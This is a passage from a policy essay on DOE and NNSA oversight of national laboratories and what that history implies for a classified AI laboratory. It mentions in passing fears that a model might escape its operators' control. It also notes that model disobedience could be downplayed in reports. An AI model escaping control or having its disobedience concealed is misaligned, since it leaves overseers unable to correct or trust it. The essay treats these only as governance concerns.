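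NNSA was slower to remove rules. Of the 91 requirements it had listed as burdensome, it committed to reviewing only 16 in 2019. Some scientists at the laboratories still did not know whose approval they needed for particular actions. Senior scientists estimated that they spent up to a fifth of their time on administrative work that support staff could have done. The laboratories were partly responsible, because they had cut support staff to reduce overhead.

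The panel's most surprising example of restored autonomy was plutonium core production at Los Alamos, where federal managers gave the laboratory clear latitude over how to build up the capability. Few laboratory tasks are more hazardous, so laboratories can evidently have technical freedom even in dangerous work. Los Alamos's low score for construction in 2025 suggests that such freedom does not guarantee good management.

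Two years later, Barela and colleagues gave a less favorable account. They found that reviews and decisions about risk had moved from the sites to NNSA headquarters. Federal staff routinely reviewed purchases under $5 million, even though NNSA had already approved the contractors' purchasing procedures. These reviews took weeks and usually produced few or minor edits. Sandia expected to need four departments for project controls on the new W87-1 warhead, a job one person had done on the earlier W87-0.

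The two accounts are compatible, because people can get on well with an overseer who still has to approve everything. NNSA's workload had also grown: it planned to complete five warhead programs and at least six major construction projects in the next 20 years, after completing one warhead program in the previous 20. Barela's team thought inexperienced federal managers had responded to the growing workload and tight schedules by giving more detailed direction, and inexperienced laboratory staff had deferred to them. A new warhead may also have more controls because the project is harder, so Sandia's comparison does not show how many were unnecessary.

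Barela and colleagues wanted federal officials to stop approving individual purchases and instead audit a sample of completed ones. A site whose purchasing system failed several audits would lose some of its freedom. They also suggested treating requests to headquarters as approved if nobody answered by a deadline. Officials would then bear the consequences of their own delays, though an overworked official might refuse requests to be safe.

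### Who decides what scientists earn

Almost everyone Barela's team interviewed said the weapons sites struggled to attract and keep qualified people. NNSA's contractors had to negotiate pay and benefits with the agency, often at length, and then wait for a written decision. The team recommended that NNSA drop most of these controls and let contractors manage pay within a budget.

This system is slow, which is a strong argument against it, since a good candidate may take another job while the contractor waits. There is less evidence that federal control of pay caused the shortage. The interviewees also mentioned security clearances, location, the wish to work from home and moral doubts about nuclear weapons. The team did not compare resignations at sites with tighter and looser pay rules.

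Their most striking figure, that about 40 percent of employees had five years' experience or less, is also weak evidence about retention, because the laboratories had been expanding rapidly. Suppose a laboratory grows from 1,000 employees to 1,300 in five years, and 40 percent of the 1,300 are new. Then 780 of the original employees remain and 220 have left, a loss of about 5 percent a year, which many employers would consider good. The laboratories' actual losses may have been higher.

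In March 2025 Secretary of Energy Chris Wright ordered officials to drop most federal controls on the laboratories' pay. Pay plans had previously needed annual reviews, and the department had to approve any changes, according to Zhang (2025), in *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories*. The director of the Thomas Jefferson laboratory, who had wanted the change, predicted that it could cut the time needed to bring in key staff by up to 40 percent. The department now checks the laboratories' pay decisions afterwards through annual audits, much as Barela's team had proposed for purchases.

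### Construction since 2025

Wright's memorandum also changed the rules for construction. Until then, a senior federal official had to approve each stage of a project costing more than $50 million, from the choice of design to the start of operations. Wright allowed this authority to be delegated for projects costing less than $300 million. For projects between $300 million and $1 billion, he limited independent reviews to certain stages if the project was going well. He also told officials to make wider use of an NNSA scheme that adapts the department's safety rules for construction subcontractors to the risk of the job.

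The laboratory directors had proposed many of these changes. The senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the department worried about cost overruns and asked GAO to investigate. In July 2026, GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining* reported that the department's offices had used the new authority differently.

| Office | Projects costing $300 million or less | Delegated to laboratory directors |
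|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 28 | 20 |
| Office of Nuclear Energy | 3 | 2 |
| NNSA | 13 | 0 |

The Office of Science kept control of eight projects, for reasons including staff shortages at a laboratory, poor progress and nuclear hazards. Directors who received authority had to keep reporting cost and schedule data, and the office could take the authority back if a project ran into trouble. This arrangement is close to what the 2015 commission wanted, because officials can tighten control over one project without tightening it over the others.

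NNSA's lawyers advised that approving these stages was an inherently governmental function, which no contractor could perform, although the Office of Science had already let contractors approve them at nine laboratories. DOE's new construction order, *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (August 2026), allows delegation at any laboratory, site or plant run under a management and operating contract, even above $300 million for low-risk projects with a good record. But it does not require delegation, and NNSA's head can still set separate policies unless the Secretary objects.

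GAO noted that frequent reviews by outside experts had helped the Office of Science manage its projects well, and that its better results had got it off the High Risk List in 2009. The new policy removes the requirement for many of these reviews. Officials replied that they could still order a review and would focus on projects in trouble. That works only if they learn of the trouble in time, and one purpose of the regular reviews was to find problems early.

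Nobody yet knows whether delegation saves money. The Office of Science had not estimated the savings and had no plan to do so. After GAO objected, the department agreed to compare streamlined projects with traditional ones by September 2027.

This comparison will probably make the reform look better than it is, because the office did not delegate some of the projects it was worried about. Most of the delegated projects are also a weak test of a director's judgment. Of the 20, one was complete by January 2026 and 15 had started construction, so federal officials had probably made most of the important decisions before the directors took over. The four at an earlier stage will be a better test.

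### Fewer orders and fewer officials

The department's wider review of its directives, first called Project Velocity, covered roughly 80 orders, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). The first phase ended in August, but Berkeley Lab told its staff that updating its own policies and training to match would take further weeks and months, so it is too early to say how much time scientists will save.

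Some of the reduction is rearrangement, since a laboratory can lose an order from its list and still have to do much the same work under another document. Four of the eight orders that Fermilab removed from its contract list on 18 August came from the series that deals mainly with security. The same day, Fermilab added a new order called Safeguards and Security Program, which probably absorbed some of their contents. Similarly, the DOE Office of Nuclear Energy's *Implementation of Department of Energy Oversight Policy* (2025) replaced the department-wide order on oversight with the office's own version.

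Other changes have more substance, and the nuclear safety board disliked some of them. In December 2024 the department stopped requiring its nuclear facilities to use an engineering society's standard for quality assurance, and removed its requirements for safety software. According to DNFSB's *Annual Directives Letter* (2026), the board warned that safety controls might become less reliable and that the change could give federal field offices more oversight work. Oversight takes more work when contractors choose their own methods, because officials have to judge whether each method is good enough instead of checking against one known standard. Kansas City had avoided this problem by replacing departmental rules with established outside standards.

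The board also complained in March 2026 that it could no longer tell which safety standards the department planned to revise that year. It asked the department to keep using its normal system for comments on draft orders, or a comparable one. A faster process may help the laboratories for now, but a later Secretary could use it to restore the old requirements just as quickly.

E&E News' *How Chris Wright remade DOE* reported that the department had meanwhile cut thousands of positions. Staff cuts loosen control without anyone deciding which controls to give up. Laboratories could benefit if the people who left had been duplicating one another's inspections, but they could also wait longer for any approval that still needs a federal signature.

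### What made autonomy last

Leaders supported all of these reforms at the start, so their support cannot explain why some lasted. At Kansas City and SLAC, the contractor already had something to replace the federal rules. Kansas City had industrial standards, and SLAC had a university that already paid people, handled their complaints and answered to another federal agency for its salaries. A newly created company with no other business would have less to put in the rules' place. Site leaders' low opinion of most of the parent companies of NNSA's contractors suggests another reason why the SLAC model has transferred poorly to other sites.

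It also helps to write the freedom into the contract. According to the department's new construction order, cancelling an order does not remove it from any contract, and the contractor must follow the old requirements until the contract is amended. This keeps obsolete rules in force, but it can also protect a laboratory whose contract no longer contains them, because a new Secretary would have to amend the contract to restore them. The protection is limited, since a contracting officer can add an order without the contractor's consent. Even so, SLAC's terms lasted through two changes of administration, whereas Mission First ended after a single break-in.

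Each success involved a single site with relatively low risks, where federal and contractor staff had agreed on the details. Neither reform seems to have been tested by a serious failure at its site. The Office of Science's construction projects may provide that test. Laboratory directors are in charge of 20 of them, so one will probably go wrong eventually, and the office will then have to decide whether to withdraw authority from that director or from all of them.

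## What does the record predict for a privately managed classified AI laboratory?

Kansas City and SLAC recovered authority over work that many other organisations also do, such as machining parts and setting salaries. Few other organisations would do the same work as a laboratory that developed the most advanced AI in secret. Since 2024 several writers have predicted that the US government will need such a laboratory, or proposed one, but they have said little about how officials would manage it.

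### Who has proposed such a laboratory

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential prediction in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to have some kind of project under way by 2027 or 2028 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the government might deal with the AI companies as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them, but he did not specify the details.

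Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, drew on more than 100 interviews to plan a national project. They asked whether the government should nationalise the leading AI companies or hire them as contractors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under direct government control.

Some writers have named the national laboratories as a model or host for a classified AI laboratory. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the Department of Energy and its laboratories "natural starting points" for secure partnerships with AI companies. It associates such partnerships with contracts of more than twenty years and governance that both sides determine. Long contracts would not be enough to protect a company's autonomy, since many of the energy laboratories' contractors stayed for 40 years and still lost much of theirs.

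*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the research side of both companies into something like national laboratories, with closer oversight by Congress and pay in line with the civil service. The result would resemble the one Department of Energy laboratory run by federal employees more than the 16 run by contractors, because it would give up the freedom over pay that the government hired contractors to get.

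The most detailed plan for a contractor-run body is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Under it, the Department of Commerce would sponsor a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) to test AI models and study their risks, but not to build the most advanced ones. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC with about 700 staff and a yearly budget of about $130 million.

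In its one sentence on the Department of Energy's oversight, an appendix to the Federation's plan links complaints of micromanagement to the department's shift from checking transactions to checking systems. But the order was mostly the reverse. Galvin's task force complained of detailed control in 1995, ten years before the department introduced contractor assurance, and officials hoped the shift would reduce that control.

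Other writers doubt that the government will house the work at all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a fully state-run project very unlikely because of its cost, the legal obstacles and the government's lack of capacity. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that officials will instead add controls one after another without taking ownership. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues that AI depends more on a large network of firms than on secluded scientists, and a Lawfare article argues that the broader Apollo program is a better model. Energy Secretary Chris Wright expects private capital to drive most AI development, according to GovCIO Media's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*.

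The department's partnerships with AI companies so far fit Wright's view. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put a reasoning model on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at the three weapons laboratories. The company builds the model elsewhere and the laboratory uses it, so the government can use AI for much of its secret work without running a secret AI laboratory. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes earlier work with Los Alamos on whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. A 2024 Senate bill aimed to expand AI computing at all 17 laboratories, according to Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* (2024). The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan and a budget act then formalised the push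 for partnerships, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*.

### The pause in cryptography research

In 2026 the government began to control some research inside AI companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

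The National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking agency, which is separate from NNSA, asked all three companies to pause. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had practically stopped in November. OpenAI had also paused, though VandeHei was not sure that every company had complied.

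In December, the agency was also considering tougher rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, and the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research.

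### The argument from the energy laboratories

Nobody seems to have worked out what the energy laboratories' history implies for a classified AI laboratory. A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. The sponsoring agency would supervise the laboratory much as NNSA supervises the weapons laboratories.
2. The laboratory would do dangerous and secret work, and Congress would watch it closely.
3. A serious incident would sooner or later lead officials to tighten control, and they would be slow to relax it.
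4. The contract would not stop them.

If all this is true, the private manager would lose most of the freedom that was the reason for hiring it.

### Would the sponsor behave like NNSA?

This premise is the easiest to doubt, because the sponsor seems to matter more than the contract. The Office of Science and NNSA belong to the same department and use the same type of contract, yet their laboratories had very different relations with their overseers in 2015. Outside the department, the Air Force had at most two people on site at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does secret defense research, while NASA had 31 at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

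But Lincoln's experience does not show that a defense sponsor would leave an AI laboratory alone. Lincoln had fewer resident officials than Sandia, but it reported more external assessments per dollar, so it was not obviously inspected less. The National Security Agency, also part of the Defense Department, got three companies to stop a line of research even though it had no management contract with any of them.

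It is unclear which agency would sponsor the laboratory. The Energy Department has the sites and the supercomputers, but the intelligence agencies have been gaining influence. In October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a federal task force on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). VandeHei considers the National Security Agency the only federal body with the skill and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities.

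A sponsor's expertise affects how it supervises. The rules on FFRDCs require the government to have enough of its own experts to judge a center's work, and the Federation of American Scientists would give this role to a small AI office at Commerce. At NNSA, Barela and colleagues thought that inexperienced federal managers had given more detailed direction. They also found that program offices often sent the sites conflicting priorities. An AI laboratory that served the military, the spy agencies and the Energy Department at once could easily face similar conflicts.

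### Danger, secrecy and attention from Congress

The laboratory would be secret by design, and a project costing billions would certainly interest Congress. A data center is a fairly ordinary industrial building, so a weapons laboratory's rules on radiation and plutonium would not apply. Officials would worry instead that someone might steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and are enough to copy it), or that a model might attack computer systems or escape its operators' control.

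The absence of plutonium would offer little protection from close control, as the size of Sandia's field office suggests.

The 2015 commission proposed letting laboratories follow outside standards, but not for classified activities. At a classified AI laboratory, the proposal would therefore cover little more than payroll, catering and unclassified software.

Even if officials wanted to accept outside standards for the core work, they would have few to choose from. The Federation of American Scientists proposed its laboratory because nobody yet has trusted methods for evaluating advanced AI. An official who cannot cite an accepted standard will find it safer to ask for another review.

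### How likely is an incident?

Los Alamos had four prominent incidents between 1999 and 2014, or one every four years: the espionage case, the missing disks, the removal of classified information in 2006 and the burst waste drum. If incidents happened independently at that rate, a laboratory would have a 71 percent chance of at least one during a five-year contract. Los Alamos is notorious, and nobody knows the rate for an AI laboratory. At a quarter of the Los Alamos rate, the chance would be 27 percent in five years and 71 percent in twenty. A manager who plans to stay for decades should therefore expect an incident.

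The federal task force began by telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). An AI laboratory would start under this scrutiny, without the decades of looser supervision that the energy laboratories had first.

Officials do not always respond to an incident by requiring more approvals. After the waste drum burst in 2014, they acted mainly against the contractor responsible.

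The cryptography pause suggests that officials might not wait for an incident before intervening. They worried about where the companies' discovery would lead, although none of the companies had lost a secret or broken a rule, as far as the published accounts show. Success at an AI laboratory could itself bring tighter control, whereas good work at an energy laboratory usually earns more freedom, at least in theory.

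The pause also covered all three companies, much as the Secretary of Energy stopped the use of classified disks throughout the department in 2004. The broad scope was better justified this time, because each company's models might make similar discoveries.

### Could the contract, or the company, resist?

A management and operating contract gives the operator little protection, but an AI company would have more bargaining power than most Department of Energy contractors. Those contractors often own almost nothing at the site, so the government can replace the company and keep the buildings, the equipment and most of the staff. An AI company may own its models and chips and earn its revenue from other customers. If officials demanded too many approvals, it could decline the next contract and take much of what the government needed with it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI,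 an NPT for AI* argues that the government would want willing partners, and that companies are most likely to be willing if they can profit.

This advantage shrinks once the work is secret. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research if the government classified it. A company that left could hardly take results its staff had no right to see, and it would also have to leave behind any chips the government had paid for.

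A determined government can also change the rules. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard (2026), who worked on the technical side of a frontier AI company, assumes that the government could rewrite the law, invoke emergency powers or seize property. He calls these companies "fickle and temperamental beasts". A seizure might disappoint the government because the researchers could resign, and a trained model loses its value quickly if nobody is building its successor.

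The three companies that paused their cryptography research had plenty of bargaining power but apparently did not use it. That may be because they agreed with the request, as Altman's remarks suggest, or because cryptography is a small part of their business. A case in which a company accepted limits on its main products would be more informative.

Outside revenue also creates a legal problem under the conflict-of-interest rules for FFRDCs. A company that sells AI models would learn secrets about the government's needs and other companies' products, then compete with those companies. Barela and colleagues thought that NNSA's award fees alone might create conflicts between the parent companies, their boards and the laboratories. A company with a large business of its own would face much greater temptation. The usual remedy is to separate the laboratory from its parent, but that would defeat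 much of the purpose of hiring such a company.

### When tight control is the purpose

Many supporters of a government project would see some loss of autonomy as a benefit. Aschenbrenner wants extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and "reduced freedom to leave". Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says the companies might not fix this themselves because a company that spends enough to keep out state-backed hackers risks falling behind its competitors.

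The evidence for theft on the scale Harris and Harris describe comes largely from unnamed insiders, some of whom had quarrelled with their employers over security, and from intelligence professionals, whose job is to look for spying. Harris and Harris also cite public cases, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets. Theft is a serious danger even if they exaggerate its scale.

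A laboratory that uses strict guards, isolated networks and limits on visitors to prevent theft fails if the model weights leak anyway or if control spreads to matters unrelated to theft, but not merely because its scientists dislike the restrictions. The energy laboratories' history gives reason to fear both kinds of failure. For example, NNSA's security fee at Los Alamos mostly rewarded compliance milestones.

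The central vaults that Los Alamos adopted for its classified disks are a better example. An AI laboratory could similarly keep its model weights on a few machines and strictly limit who can copy them, without having to ask federal permission to start an experiment or hire an accountant.

Security cannot be fully separated from management. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and Reuters notes that the companies employ experts from all over the world. Ordinary clearance rules would exclude many of them. Losing them could damage some teams more than any control on pay, and no contract reform would fix that.

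### Three places to put the work

The government could build an NNSA-style site, sponsor an FFRDC through a defense agency, or approve a company's own building for classified work, making it a cleared facility.

| | NNSA-style site | Defense-sponsored FFRDC | Company's cleared facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the buildings and chips | Government | Depends on the sponsoring agreement | Company |
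| Main means of federal control | Directives, approvals, budget lines and fees | Choice of tasks and funding, with few staff on site | Security rules, terms of purchase and requests to stop work |
| Operator's other business | Kept apart from the site | Must not conflict with the public role | Continues |
| Closest example | Sandia | MIT Lincoln Laboratory | The companies that paused cryptography research |
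| Main danger | Approvals pile up | Too small, or closed to the leading companies | Officials see too little, then intervene abruptly |

The NNSA-style site gives the government the most certain control and best fits the pessimist's argument. It makes sense if officials conclude that, as with nuclear weapons, no private owner should hold the finished system. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a chief executive should not command something so powerful.

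A defense-sponsored FFRDC has the best record of working with few federal staff on site. It would suit secret testing and analysis, where independence from the companies is an advantage. It would probably not suit building the largest models, because the conflict-of-interest rules are hard to reconcile with a company that sells them, and none of the defense-sponsored centers in the 2015 commission's comparison was close to the size of a $5 billion laboratory.

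A company working in its own cleared facility would keep its pay system, its suppliers and its right to refuse work. This form would probably preserve the most management freedom, but the company would start with the security that worries Harris and Harris. Federal officials would also see the work less often, so they might learn of a problem late and react by stopping everything. VandeHei reports that the administration has already quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, a practice he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". A company might prefer a written contract and a dozen resident officials to rules it cannot see in advance.

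The cleared facility seems the better starting point for building frontier models, provided the government pays for stronger security and tests it independently. An NNSA-style site would be harder to undo if it went wrong.

### How many overseers?

A classified AI laboratory with a budget of $5 billion a year, twice Sandia's in 2014, would have about 160 federal overseers on site if it had Sandia's ratio of overseers to budget. It would have 93 at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's ratio and at most 11 at Lincoln's.

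These figures are only a rough guide, because the number of overseers does not rise steadily with the budget. NNSA had between 81 and 86 people at each of its three laboratories, although Los Alamos received about two-thirds more from the department than Livermore, judging by the fee figures that Glauthier and colleagues published. If NNSA needs a field office of roughly 80 people at any large laboratory, the estimate for the AI laboratory should be 80 overseers rather than 160.

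An AI laboratory would also spend its money differently. If most of its budget went on chips and electricity, it might employ only 1,500 people, compared with about 11,000 at Sandia. At Sandia's ratio of overseers to employees, it would then have 11 overseers, which is also the most it would have at Lincoln's ratio of overseers to budget. The estimate therefore depends as much on whether overseers are scaled to staff or to budget as on which sponsor is used for comparison.

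Counting overseers would miss some of their control, because officials could monitor a data center remotely by reading its access logs. That takes few people and might intrude on researchers more than a whole field office does. Even 160 overseers, at $250,000 each, would cost only $40 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the budget. The larger expense would be any time that researchers and machines spent waiting for them.

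### Pay, computing and delay

The freedom to set pay would matter more to an AI laboratory than it does to most energy laboratories. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the maximum salary for most government workers, and senior researchers earn five times that maximum or more. A contractor can offer such salaries only if the government agrees to reimburse them.

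Secretary Wright dropped most controls on the energy laboratories' pay by memorandum in 2025, and a successor could restore them. Salaries of this size would be an obvious target. Overspending at other agencies prompted the conference rules of 2012, and one embarrassing news story about a researcher's bonus could similarly prompt new rules on pay. Schneier and Sanders accept that some employees would leave rather than take civil-service pay. If enough of the best researchers left, the laboratory would be secure and well supervised but no longer at the frontier.

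The energy laboratories' budget rules would suit computing badly. Suppose $2 billion of the $5 billion went to computing, and Congress gave computing its own budget line. Under the rule for the department's weapons programs, officials could move at most $5 million into or out of that line before going to Congress, which is less than one day's spending on computing. If the whole laboratory had a single line, the director could move money between computing and salaries without it counting toward that limit.

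Temporary budgets would cause trouble even if the laboratory had a single budget line. In the White House budget office's example, a 76-day continuing resolution releases 20.82 percent of the annual rate. This laboratory would get about $1.04 billion, so it could not pay for a $1.5 billion order of chips in October. A company with its own money could place the order and charge the government later for computing time.

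Waiting would hurt an AI laboratory more than a physics laboratory, because the field moves faster. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months of cryptography research to the pause, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The energy department once took between 44 and 77 days to distribute funds after a program asked for a change. A delay that long on an essential step would use up about half or more of a 90-day lead.

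Most delays do not hold up an essential step, and staff can usually do other work in the meantime. The cost of waiting is easier to calculate for chips. If $2 billion worth of chips lose their value evenly over four years, they lose about $1.4 million a day. That is slightly more than Idaho's estimate of what an entire three-month security inspection cost the laboratory. Leaving all the chips idle for 77 days would waste about $105 million. A laboratory would almost never do that, but idle chips lose enough value each day that one person on site should be able to approve the next experiment.

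### Early signs of lost autonomy

The energy laboratories lost their management autonomy through many small steps, most of which seemed reasonable at the time, and few laboratories recorded the hours they spent on inspections. An AI laboratory should therefore start measuring oversight on its first day. For each type of approval, it could record how many days officials take and how often they change anything. If reviews take weeks and change little, as Barela and colleagues found with small purchases, the laboratory is losing time for very little protection.

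Autonomy also shrinks when a site manager who could approve a computing request in January needs a signature from headquarters by June, even if no written rule has changed. The same is true if one pool of computing money is split into 50 allocations with separate milestones. Another warning sign is growth in the laboratory's own compliance staff, like the growth Sandia expected for its new warhead.

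An incident elsewhere would be a particularly good test of officials' motives. If another AI company lost its model weights, a quick check of the laboratory's defenses would be prudent, but a permanent new approval requirement for every experiment would suggest that officials were protecting themselves.

If the laboratory's staff report fewer security lapses, they may have become more careful or learned that they will be punished for reporting them. Comparing their reports with independent inspectors' findings would help to tell which. Some of the department's cleanup contractors labelled serious failures as suggestions, and an AI laboratory could do the same when a model disobeys its operators.

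Outsiders could learn how many overseers and inspections the weapons laboratories had because the department let the 2015 commission publish the figures. Officials at a classified AI laboratory might keep such figures secret. They would have little reason to, since a foreign spy could learn almost nothing about a model from how many days someone waited for permission to buy the server it runs on.
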